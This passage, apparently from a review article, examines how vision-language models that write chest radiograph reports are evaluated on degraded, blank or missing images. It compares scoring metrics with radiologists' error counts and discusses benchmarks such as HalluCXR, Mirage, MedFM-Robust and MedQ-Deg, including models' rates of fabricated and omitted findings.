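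On a degraded film, however, the image model works from the same poor pixels as the model it is grading. RadRef is undefined if every probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the image model gives a high probability to an absent finding, a report that fabricates that finding will count as correct. The choice of image model matters a great deal. For findings marked present in a candidate report but absent in the reference, Schwartz's group found that MedGemma-27B gave an average probability of 0.30, while the much smaller MedGemma-4B gave 0.75. The group tested whether RadRef depends on the image by swapping films between patients. This check is useful, but it does not show how RadRef behaves when the film is blurred.

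### How well the scores agree with radiologists

The standard test is ReXVal, a dataset that pairs each of 50 MIMIC-CXR reports with four candidates. Each candidate is a real report on another patient, chosen because it scored highly under BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 or CheXbert similarity. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates.

Ostmeier's group measured agreement on ReXVal with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a score and the radiologists order every pair of reports the same way and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Tau against the total error count was 0.35 for BLEU, 0.56 for ROUGE-L, 0.57 for RadGraph F1, 0.61 for RadCliQ and 0.63 for GREEN.

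ROUGE-L does surprisingly well here for a score that only measures shared words. Schwartz and colleagues offer a likely reason. Report length alone correlated with the radiologists' error counts, with a tau of 0.55. Long reports contain more statements that can be wrong, and complicated patients have long reports. The group therefore compared only candidate reports for the same film and calculated how often each score rated the one with fewer errors as better, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

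| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |

Neither BLEU-4 nor ROUGE-L did significantly better than chance on any of these comparisons. The test was difficult for BLEU because every candidate report already scored well on at least one metric, and one had the highest BLEU score. But developers comparing good models need a metric that can identify the best of several plausible reports, and BLEU could not do this reliably.

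CheXbert F1 tracked omissions, but its result for false findings was indistinguishable from chance. RadGraph F1 showed the reverse pattern. An experiment on degraded films that used only one of these scores could easily miss either the omissions or the false findings.

Scores agree less closely with radiologists' error counts when tested on machine-written drafts. Xu's group had radiologists mark the errors in 624 drafts by three models, three drafts for each of 208 examinations. GREEN's tau with significant errors was 0.18 (signed so that higher is better), compared with 0.63 for all errors on ReXVal. BLEU and RadGraph F1 were close to 0. Drafts with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more significant errors, perhaps because drafts that list many findings include more real ones and more false ones.

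When Xu's group compared drafts for the same examination, CheXbert F1 again tracked omissions well, with a tau of 0.50. No score had a statistically significant correlation with false findings, and GREEN's tau of 0.08 was the highest. BLEU had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the total number of significant errors in this comparison, with a tau of 0.15.

Schwartz's group also had two radiologists check 100 drafts by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad against the films. CRIMSON was the only score that did better than chance on false findings when compared with each radiologist's judgments, at 76% for both. No score did better than chance on omissions when compared with the second radiologist's judgments.

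Some of this poor performance comes from the radiologists, who disagree about errors so often that no score can agree closely with their judgments. In that study, the reliability of one reader's error count was only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In ReXVal, two radiologists typically differed by 0.83 significant errors per report. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a test in which a language model inserted errors meant to be significant into 300 CT reports. Radiologists logged 1,582 errors and called only 29% of them significant. They disagreed more about whether errors were significant than about whether they existed.

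Few of these tests examine uncertainty, although a good report on a poor film often has to express it. RadEvalX is an exception. Two of its eight error categories are for uncertainty, but it covers only 100 pairs of reports, according to *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026).

### How label F1 can hide a decline

Suppose a model reads clear films with a sensitivity of 0.50, meaning that it reports half of the real cases of some finding. Its specificity is 0.90, so it invents the finding in 10% of patients without it. On poor films it gets worse at both, with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.85. But poor films tend to come from sicker patients, so assume that 35% of them show the finding, compared with 20% of the clear ones. For a prevalence *π*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the F1 formula becomes:

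$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi s}{\pi(1+s) + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

The results for 2,000 scans are:

| | Clear films | Poor films | Poor films with prevalence unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Real cases reported | 200 | 315 | 180 |
| Omissions | 200 | 385 | 220 |
| Fabrications | 160 | 195 | 240 |
| F1 | 0.526 | 0.521 | 0.439 |

Total errors rise from 360 to 580, but F1 changes by only 0.005. Higher prevalence makes a high F1 easier to achieve, which here almost exactly offsets the model's decline. A model that reported the finding in every patient without using the image would have an F1 of 0.33 at a prevalence of 20%, 0.52 at 35%, and 0.75 in an intensive care unit where 60% of patients had the finding.

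So a study that compares good films from one group of patients with poor films from another cannot rely on F1. It should report sensitivity and specificity, or compare the good films with degraded copies of the same films so that prevalence stays fixed. Even then, F1 alone does not show whether the model missed more findings or invented more. On the clear films above, a model that found 240 of the 400 real cases and invented 272 would also have an F1 of 0.526.

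Pooling labels can also hide errors on rare findings. *RadPhi-3* (2024) calculates F1 over all 14 labels together (micro-averaging), so common findings have the most influence on the score. Jiang's group calculates F1 for each label and takes the mean (macro-averaging), which gives rare findings equal weight. Pneumothorax makes up about 2% of the positive labels in the MIMIC-CXR training examinations. A model that missed every pneumothorax and got everything else right would score 0.99 with micro-averaging and 0.93 with macro-averaging. Two papers can therefore report quite different "CheXbert F1" values for the same drafts.

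Neither average accounts for severity, so missing a pacemaker counts as much as missing a pneumothorax when the labels are pooled. GREEN separates significant from insignificant errors but gives every significant error the same weight. Baharoon's group built 30 test cases on which three chest radiologists agreed how the candidate reports should rank, including cases that set a dangerous error against a harmless one. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, CheXbert 8 and BLEU 4. The group also developed CRIMSON and designed the cases around the weaknesses it was meant to fix, so its perfect result is weaker evidence than it appears.

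The fixed label list also hides errors in side and severity. A draft can place a left effusion on the right, or call a small one large, without changing any CheXbert label. An invented abnormality also goes undetected if it is not on the list. RadRef's list is longer but does not record side or severity either.

The scoring of uncertain findings, which poor films should produce often, depends on conventions that papers rarely discuss. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) treats uncertain CheXbert labels as not positive. Under this rule, "possible small effusion" counts as no effusion, so the score neither penalizes a hedged fabrication nor credits a hedged true finding. Schwartz's group treats a hedged finding as present. A model that hedges more as images get worse could therefore appear to invent fewer findings under the first rule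 and more under the second. The conformal prediction study also gave an F1 of 1 to each of 12 pairs in which neither report had a positive label, although F1 is undefined (0/0) in that case and has to be set by convention.

The choice of score can change whether a remedy seems to work. *MEDHEVAL* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) tested PAI, a method that increases a model's attention to the image, on LLaVA-Med-1.5. On open-ended questions about chest films, the CheXbert score rose from 18.4 to 23.1 and the RadGraph score from 5.0 to 9.1. In the same test, recall fell from 13.3% to 7.8%, and CHAIR, a measure of hallucinated content, worsened from 19.7 to 24.1. A paper that reported only the two clinical scores could have presented PAI as an improvement.

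All scores that use a reference also inherit its mistakes, so a nodule that both the radiologist and the model missed counts as agreement.

### A test in which captions seemed to survive corruption

These problems affect how to read *MedFM-Robust* (2026), one of the broadest tests of medical models on degraded images. Cui, Huang and colleagues applied 40 kinds of corruption to eight types of medical image. Twelve were general, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, and 28 imitated faults of particular machines, such as metal streaks in CT or scatter in X-rays. The group set five levels of severity using SSIM, a measure of how closely two images match, which equals 1 when they are identical. SSIM was 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50–0.59 at the most severe.

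The group tested LLaVA-Med, MedGemma, MedGemma-1.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash on writing captions, answering questions and drawing a box around a named structure, with 500 samples for each task.

| | Captioning | Question answering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ROCOv2 | OmniMedVQA | MeCoVQA |
| Extra training | none | none | LoRA, for the medical models |
| Measure | BLEU | share of answers correct | share of boxes overlapping the true one by at least half |
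| Change under corruption | loss below 0.02 for every model, or less than 7% | Gemini lost 36.1 points from 67.0%; the others lost less than 8 | MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, MedGemma-1.5 from 69.2% to 29.0% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Without it, the general-purpose models could hardly localise anything, even on clean images, so their results are of little use for judging the effects of corruption. Compression and Gaussian noise lowered localisation scores most, by about 33 points each. Blur lowered question-answering scores most, by around 8 points. No type of corruption lowered captioning scores by as much as 0.025 BLEU.

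Cui's group conclude that captioning is robust and suggest that it relies on "higher-level semantic cues" that survive noise and blur. They may be partly right. A model can often still recognize a noisy picture as a chest CT, and a caption that names the scan and the body part may need little more. MedGemma also lost only 3.1 points on question answering, where a wrong answer does lower the score, so some untrained models may really cope well with these corruptions.

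Alternatively, the captions may have become less accurate without BLEU reflecting it. Gemini's results make this plausible. Corruption cut its accuracy on questions by more than half, so its captions probably became less accurate too, unless its answers failed for some other reason, such as refusals. A loss of 0.02 is also compatible with serious mistakes. In a 50-word report that otherwise matches its reference, changing "no effusion" to "small effusion" lowers BLEU-1 by 0.02 if "small" appears nowhere else in the reference.

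The comparison between tasks cannot show whether localisation collapsed because it is a harder task, since each task had its own images and its own measure. The tasks also differed in the extra training, which was probably important. In the same study, LoRA also made models that outline organs and lesions more sensitive to corruption, with overlap falling by an average of 0.048, compared with 0.025 after full retraining. Much of the collapse in localisation may therefore come from how the group trained the models rather than from the difficulty of the task.

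The stable BLEU scores are therefore weak evidence that captions stay accurate, and no evidence about the rate of fabrications or omissions in radiology reports. A more informative test would compare captions from clean and corrupted versions of the same images, graded by radiologists or with a score that separates false from missing findings. It would also include captions generated from a blank image. If those had BLEU scores nearly as high as the rest, the small drop under corruption would be very weak evidence of accuracy.

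## Error rates with an intact image and with no image at all

Vision-language models make many errors even on intact images, so a study of degraded scans needs that error rate as its baseline. A test with no image is the extreme case of degradation. The model's output then comes only from its training and the prompt, so it shows what the model tends to report without visual evidence.

### Errors on unaltered films

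*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) provides the broadest baseline for chest films. Wang and Li tested six models on 856 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR. Five of the models write text, while the sixth, BiomedCLIP, only lists the CheXpert labels that match the image closely enough. Each model received every film three times, once with a request to describe all findings, once with a yes/no question about one finding, and once with a request for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the image.

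A program searched the 15,408 outputs for 12 of the CheXpert labels and compared what it found with the labels from the radiologist's report. An output counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one fabrication or omission. The share of hallucinated outputs ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL. But these totals combine three very different tasks, and only the open-ended description resembles report generation.

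| Model | Open-ended description | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis | Normal films, all three requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 43.4% |

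The error rates for descriptions are so high partly because a description counts as wrong if even one of 12 labels is wrong, and a long description gives a model more chances to get one wrong. The yes/no rates look better than they are because the right answer to 79% of the questions was "yes", and LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 50.0% and 52.7%, respectively, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.1 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 74.2%.

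Across all models, fabrication rates were highest for lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%), all common findings. Omission rates were highest for enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8%), fracture (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%), all rare in the sample. Only 18 films showed a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax, so those two rates are rough. Some of the "fabricated" opacities may be differences in wording. If the radiologist wrote "atelectasis" and the model wrote "opacity", the program can count a fabrication even though both described the same shadow.

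On the 153 films with no positive label, every error is a fabrication. Wang and Li pool the results for the three requests, and asking for a differential diagnosis strongly encourages the model to name a disease. Their figures still give a rough minimum for the descriptions alone. Gemini 3 Flash fabricated something in about 409 of its 459 outputs on these films. The other two requests can account for at most 306 of those, so at least about 103 of its 153 descriptions (67%) contained a fabrication.

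LLaVA-NeXT had about 318 such outputs. It answered "yes" to nearly every yes/no question, which is always wrong on a normal film, and it almost always made an error when asked for a differential diagnosis. That leaves at most about 22 descriptions (14%) with a fabrication, so most of the errors in its descriptions must come from abnormal films, where it missed disease or named the wrong finding. The two models have similar overall error rates (71.2% and 67.1%) but perform very differently on normal films.

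Wang and Li also conclude that models make the most dangerous errors on normal films, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their severity ratings come mostly from Gemini, which they used as a judge. When they checked 210 of its verdicts against human annotators, Gemini had flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered clean. Gemini also flagged a severe error in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's outputs on normal films, although the keyword program found an error of any kind in only 7.6%. The keyword program agreed with the annotators much more closely (F1 of 0.959).

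### Stated confidence

Every prompt in HalluCXR also included a request for a confidence level from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained an error. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1, 0.282 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.181 for BiomedCLIP and 0.113 for Gemini. InternVL2 gave too few readable values to include.

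Gemini's gap of 0.113 is hard to reconcile with its error rate. It made errors in 71.2% of its outputs, so a gap that small across all of them would mean that its average stated confidence was about 40% or lower. Perhaps most of the readable confidence values came from its yes/no answers, which were usually right. In any case, a doctor cannot use one confidence value for a whole description to work out which of its findings to doubt.

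### How far the baseline can be trusted

HalluCXR probably overstates some fabrications, because its labels omit any finding that the radiologists' reports left out. Wang and Li compressed the models they ran locally to 4 bits per weight, which can reduce accuracy. They also used general prompts, mostly general-purpose models, and no dedicated report generator. Two of the study's co-authors, trained in clinical informatics rather than radiology, did the annotation.

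Wang and Li did not screen out poor-quality MIMIC-CXR films, so poor image quality may have caused some of the errors in their "intact" baseline. The 856 films also come from only 220 patients.

A model can answer a question about an intact film correctly without using the film. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models 2,548 yes/no questions, then repeated questions with a different patient's film. When the new film reversed the correct answer, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed only 48% to 54% of the answers they had previously got right. LLaVA-Med-7B said "yes" whatever the film showed, so blur could not lower its accuracy, and a test that only compared accuracy before and after blurring would rate it as perfectly robust.

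On a balanced set of 200 cases from the same study, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The films therefore contained much information that the systems did not use.

### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and each question refers to an image that isn't there. They used GPT-5 to check the responses and counted a response as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

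All the commercial models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When Asadi's group added a common type of evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models detected the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that other software uses, but adding a line stating that one file was attached removed the difference.

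A mirage rate differs from a fabrication rate because it also counts reports that invent no disease. When GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest X-ray that it had not received, it reported clear lungs, a normal heart, no effusion and no pneumothorax. Such a report could falsely reassure a doctor whose patient's scan had failed to load. Some of the questions also lead the model towards disease, such as one that asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray.

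Asadi's group tested which diagnoses models invent by sending Gemini 3 Pro the same request 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including a chest X-ray. The prompt said that one image was attached, though none was, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. This is good evidence that the model can lean towards disease without an image. The evidence is weaker for report generation, because people who ask for a diagnosis usually have something wrong with them, and a model can learn that from text.

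### Blank images in an Italian medical exam

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the image with a blank placeholder in 60 multiple-choice questions from an Italian state exam for doctors. They chose questions that seemed to require the image and ran each model ten times.

| Model | Correct with the real image | Correct with a blank image |
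|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

Felizzi's group read GPT-4o's large drop in accuracy as a sign that, of the four models, it relied most on the image. They also report that the drop came largely from refusals to answer, which count as errors even though a doctor would want a model to refuse when the image is blank. The other three models kept most of their accuracy because the case description and the five answer options were often enough to identify the answer, or possibly because the questions were in their training data.

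The explanations are more relevant to report writing than the accuracy figures. One question showed a chest X-ray with round opacities that were ECG electrodes on the skin. When given a blank image instead, GPT-5-mini still chose the right answer and justified it by describing regularly spaced objects outside the lung. A radiology report consists of this kind of description, but it has no answer options to steer the model towards the truth. Only 8% of the questions concerned lung medicine, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how models perform on chest films.

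### Newer models, and what the prompt says about the patient

In July 2026, *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) repeated the Mirage request with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given the plain chest X-ray prompt 100 times, Claude declined every time. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in 11% of its responses, most often pneumonia. Gemini did so in about 6%, and its usual answer was "normal".

These rates are far lower than those for Phantom-0, but the models may not have improved that much. Vohra had the models fill in a form with a field for whether an image was present and let them leave the diagnosis empty, which makes it easy to decline to give one. The older tests required free text, as report generation does.

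Adding one sentence about the patient changed the results sharply. When the prompt came from a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 responses, and Claude did so in 43. For a 65-year-old white man, GPT-5.4's most common answer was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, at 41%, while Claude again declined every time. A model that declines a request without patient details may therefore still invent a diagnosis when the prompt includes them.

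Real scan requests usually include the patient's age, sex and a reason for the examination, and some report models receive the reason as input. If a film is unreadable, a note such as "cough and fever" could make the model more likely to report pneumonia in the same way, although Vohra did not test clinical notes.

### Whether the models fall back on common findings

The theory predicted that a model with little visual evidence would report common findings too often and miss rare ones. HalluCXR's results on intact films match this pattern. But its models always chose the most probable next word, or nearly the most probable. A model that chooses words this way and relies only on prevalence should omit common findings, not invent them. Fabrication rates near 30% therefore need another cause, such as misread shadows, training data with more disease than the test set, or prompting the models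 for findings.

The blank-image results fit only if the prompt counts as evidence. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suppose that a model responds to a missing image as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$P(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int P(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

Here *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *v* an image and ∅ the missing image, while *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to each image given the question. If *p̂* matches the training data, the right-hand side is the frequency of answer *a* among training examples with that question. The model is then falling back on prevalence again, except that the wording of the question now sets the prevalence. Ahmed's group add that images tend to enter training sets because they show something noteworthy, which would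 tilt *p̂* towards disease. This agrees with Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses, but the group assume that the model averages over images rather than demonstrate it.

Frequency alone does not easily explain why GPT-5.4 picked sarcoidosis. The disease is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans but rare in both groups, so a randomly chosen chest film from a young Black man would very rarely show it. GPT-5.4 seems to have picked the disease most strongly associated with the description rather than the most likely one.

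The yes/no tests show the opposite tendency, towards denying findings. Lotfinia's group replaced every film with the same picture of random noise, or with a photograph of a cat. Every answer Gemma, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma then gave about whether a finding was present was "no", so they would have omitted every real abnormality and invented none, as the theory predicts for software that always picks the likelier statement. Yet LLaVA-Med still answered "yes" every time, and a text-only version of MedGemma answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions.

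Such defaults can also come from the answer format. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) replaced the image with a black one for 128 radiology questions that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently. It then answered "no" to 81, "yes" to 32 and declined to answer 15. But its preference for "no" depended on the order of the options. On 120 questions with clean images, it answered "no" 65.8% of the time in the original order and "yes" 77.5% when the order was reversed. Such a default is not evidence of how common the findings are, and it would not carry over to a free-text report.

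### Why a poor film may not act like a missing one

A missing image is in some ways easier to handle than a poor one, because software can detect it and a model can learn to decline. In the Lotfinia study, Gemma's refusals depended heavily on what it received in place of the chest image. With no image, it declined all 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present. It declined 1,599 when given a picture of a cat, sometimes explaining that there was no chest, but only 840 when given noise. A blurred film that still looks like a chest might well produce even fewer refusals, though the study did not test one.

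Hao and Floresca tested MedGemma on images ranging from clean to black, using 256 retinal photographs that it had graded correctly. It declined to grade any of them once the image was black. At the fourth of 13 noise levels, where its confident correct answers had already fallen to the level expected from always guessing the same grade, it still graded 166 and got 97 of them wrong. A test with only a black image would have missed all of those errors. The refusals also disappeared when the option to decline moved from the end of the list to the beginning or middle.

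None of these blank-image studies graded the findings in a full report written by a dedicated report model. Given a blank image, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR might write a normal report, a typical intensive-care report or something else. That default report would show which errors to expect as image quality declines.

InternVL2 made at least one error in 97.2% of its descriptions of unaltered films, so degrading the films can raise that share by at most 2.8 percentage points. To detect further harm, researchers have to count the fabrications and omissions in each description.

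## Experiments that add noise, blur or cropping to scans

The most direct way to test whether a poor image causes errors is to give a model the same scan twice, once intact and once degraded by software. The patient, the disease and the prompt stay the same, so differences in prevalence cannot skew the comparison. Most studies repeat the test at several strengths of noise or blur to find when the output starts to change.

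A model that samples its words can produce different output from the same intact scan, so researchers need to turn sampling off or average over several runs to isolate the effect of the corruption. The strength of a corruption depends on when the software applies it. Most models shrink a scan before processing it, which can smooth away part of the noise, so noise described as severe in one study may be mild in another. When Hao and Floresca corrupted images after shrinking instead of before, the point at which MedGemma became unreliable moved by one or two steps on a 14-step scale.

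The answer key also becomes a problem when the noise, blur or cropping is most severe. Researchers take the correct answer from the intact scan, but heavy noise can hide a small nodule from any reader. The best response is then to say that the image is inadequate, and a test that accepts only "nodule" or "no nodule" gives no credit for that.

### Whole reports from noisy films

Only one published experiment, in *SERPENT-VLM* (2024), seems to have tested whole generated reports on deliberately degraded images. It added Gaussian noise to radiology images at several strengths, shifting each pixel's brightness by a random amount. At every strength, the paper's own model scored higher than LLaVA-Med and BiomedGPT, by 5–6% on BLEU-1 and 9–10% on BERTScore. *SERPENT-VLM* concludes that its model is more robust and takes the result as a sign of less hallucination.

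The scores do not support the claim about hallucination. Neither separates fabrications from omissions, and a report that reverses the diagnosis can still get a perfect BLEU-1 score. The model's steady lead is weak evidence of robustness, because it may just be the advantage the model already had on clean images. A robust model's score would fall more slowly than other models' scores as the noise increases. The developers had trained the model with an extra loss that makes it refine its own reports. On IU X-Ray, a public set of chest films, the best weighting of that loss raised BLEU-1 from 0.451 to 0.547.

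There seems to be no published experiment on whole reports from cropped radiographs or low-dose CT, and none that counts fabrications and omissions separately in reports from corrupted scans. *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (2026) found that the report model R2GenGPT scored lower on mildly suboptimal films than on standard ones, and lower still on severely suboptimal ones, but it compared different films, not corrupted copies of the same film. Cui and colleagues did test corrupted copies of the same images, and the captions appeared stable, but they scored them with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text and not clinical accuracy.

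*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) counts the two errors separately in descriptions of ordinary photographs, using a version of the general model LLaVA-1.5. It measures hallucinated content and coverage, which is how much of the picture's real content the description includes. Corruption generally lowered coverage, and noise and masked patches also increased hallucination. Cropping and rotation did the least harm.

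### Five artefacts on chest X-rays

Most of the evidence on medical images comes from tests that ask models for short answers. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, took 200 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing COVID-19 or another pneumonia, and asked models whether each was normal or diseased. They ran the same test on brain MRI and retinal scans. Software added one of five artefacts: random noise, patient motion, a bias field (a smooth drift in brightness across the image), cropping or rotation. Each artefact had a weak version that left the image readable and a strong version that made it impossible to grade.

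On the unaltered X-rays, the models' average accuracy was 0.604, where guessing gives 0.5. Weak artefacts lowered it to about 0.54, a relative drop of 10.46%. The relative drops were 3.34% on MRI and 9.06% on retinal scans.

Noise reduced accuracy the most. BiomedCLIP had the highest accuracy on the intact X-rays, at 0.760, but its accuracy fell to 0.466 under weak noise, which is no better than guessing. Because BiomedCLIP doesn't generate text, this drop is a fairly clean measure of how noise can affect an image encoder.

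The choice of films makes the size of these losses harder to interpret. The normal films and those showing ordinary pneumonia came from children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 films came from other public datasets. A model might recognise the COVID-19 films by their source, and noise could remove that clue as well as the signs of disease.

Cropping and rotation generally did less harm, probably because they leave more of the anatomy recognisable. On brain MRI, weak cropping raised the accuracy of one Claude 3.5 Sonnet version by 13.3%, to 0.739, which the researchers attribute to the removal of blank background. These experiments do not test the prediction that cropping leads to false denials about the missing part of the chest, because a model can often tell pneumonia from a healthy chest without seeing the costophrenic angles, and a one-word answer does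 not mention them.

### False alarms or missed disease

On X-rays with weak artefacts, the Claude models' sensitivity rose while their accuracy fell. Because half the films were normal, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity must have fallen by more than sensitivity rose. Refusals, which Cheng and colleagues counted as wrong answers, could explain some of that loss. But refusals would also have lowered sensitivity, so most of the loss was probably false alarms, the short-answer equivalent of fabricated findings.

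The group suggest that the models mistook artefacts for disease, since pneumonia appears as a whiter area in the lung and some artefacts whiten the image. But a model that tends to answer "diseased" when it is unsure would produce the same pattern, and the accuracy figures do not show which explanation is right.

Hao and Floresca took the 128 radiology questions from their black-image test and added noise to the images until MedGemma was confidently right on no more than half. At that level, it declined 20 questions and got 22 wrong, each time by changing a correct "yes" to "no". Under blur, 24 of its 25 errors were the same change. A false "no" to a question about a disease is an omission, but this pattern disappeared when they listed the options in reverse order, so it is poor evidence that corruption makes models miss disease.

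GPT-4o's results in the Cheng study depended even more on the prompt. On X-rays with weak motion, its sensitivity was 0.809 when the prompt asked for only a category and 0.331 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The group attributes the decline to GPT-4o refusing more often under the second prompt, so the lower figure doesn't mean that reasoning made the model miss disease it had previously found.

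MedGemma called most of the intact X-rays normal, so it had high specificity and low sensitivity on them. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model's reasoning conflicted with its final answer in 20.4% of cases on the original X-rays and in 42.7% under weak motion. A generated report could contain a similar contradiction, with an effusion in the findings and a normal chest in the impression. A reader might catch that error, but a score calculated on only one of the two sections would miss it.

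MedGemma usually leaned towards answering "normal", but not for every kind of image. On retinal photographs with real faults, its specificity was 77.5% lower in relative terms than on good ones, so it gave many more false alarms or left more questions unanswered about healthy eyes. This comparison is weaker than the X-ray one because the good and poor photographs were of different eyes, with only 50 in each group. Still, it is risky to describe a model as prone to omissions or fabrications without naming the type of image, the fault and the prompt.

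### Noticing that an image is unusable

A model could avoid both errors by pointing out that the image is too poor to read. The models in the Cheng study did so in only 11.5% of responses, on average, for X-rays with artefacts so strong that nobody could reliably grade them. They noticed noise more readily than changes in geometry. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation.

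The answer format also made a large difference here. The October 2024 version flagged noisy MRI scans in 5.1% of responses when it had to give a category, and in 62.9% when it could answer freely. This is mildly encouraging for report generation, because a report can include a remark about image quality.

Models do pick up some information about image quality. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) asked models to score the quality of corrupted medical images. They consistently gave lower scores when the corruption moved the image's internal features far from those of clean images. But sensitivity varied with the type of corruption, and the models sometimes confused corruption with clinical content. A model told to comment on quality may therefore add warnings to some sharp films that show disease and miss some poor-quality films.

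### Forty models at three levels of quality

The largest test is *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which gave 40 models 24,894 multiple-choice questions on seven types of medical image, with 18 kinds of corruption. For each kind, three radiologists looked at a continuous range of strengths and set a mild threshold, which leaves the diagnostic features intact, and a severe one, at which diagnosis is difficult but still possible. They also removed questions that could be answered from the text alone and images that had lost the necessary features, about 8.3% of the total, so wrong answers are less likely to be due to missing information than in a test with unreadable images.

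The averages in the table are calculated from the accuracies that the paper lists for each model.

| Model | Intact | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 40 | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 69.7% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
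| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 58.5% | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 45.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |

Every model was less accurate at the severe level, by 3.1 to 8.6 points. The average loss of 5.8 points is a real decline, but hardly the collapse beyond a threshold that Liu and colleagues call a "cliff effect". Three levels also cannot establish a cliff, because the distance between mild and severe is unknown and the radiologists defined the mild level as leaving the evidence intact.

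Averaged over the two corrupted levels, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for changes in brightness and contrast, 3.0 for blur and low resolution, 3.2 for noise, 4.6 for "motion" and 5.4 for "artefacts". "Motion" here means turning or shifting the whole picture, while smearing caused by a moving patient counts as blur. The "artefacts" are specific to CT, MRI and microscope slides, not chest films. The benchmark includes 1,116 questions on simulated low-dose CT, but all its questions require a single-letter answer rather than a report.

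Liu's group also used BiomedCLIP to convert 2,000 simulated and 2,000 real poor-quality images into features, and the two sets largely overlapped. The models ranked in nearly the same order on questions about the simulated images as on questions about the real ones. This is useful support for the simulation, but a stable ranking is a weak test of realism. Accuracy on intact images ranged from 43% to 74%, so a corruption that lowered each model's accuracy by a few points would leave most of the order unchanged, whether or not it was realistic. The rankings also do not show whether real and simulated faults lead to the same mix of errors.

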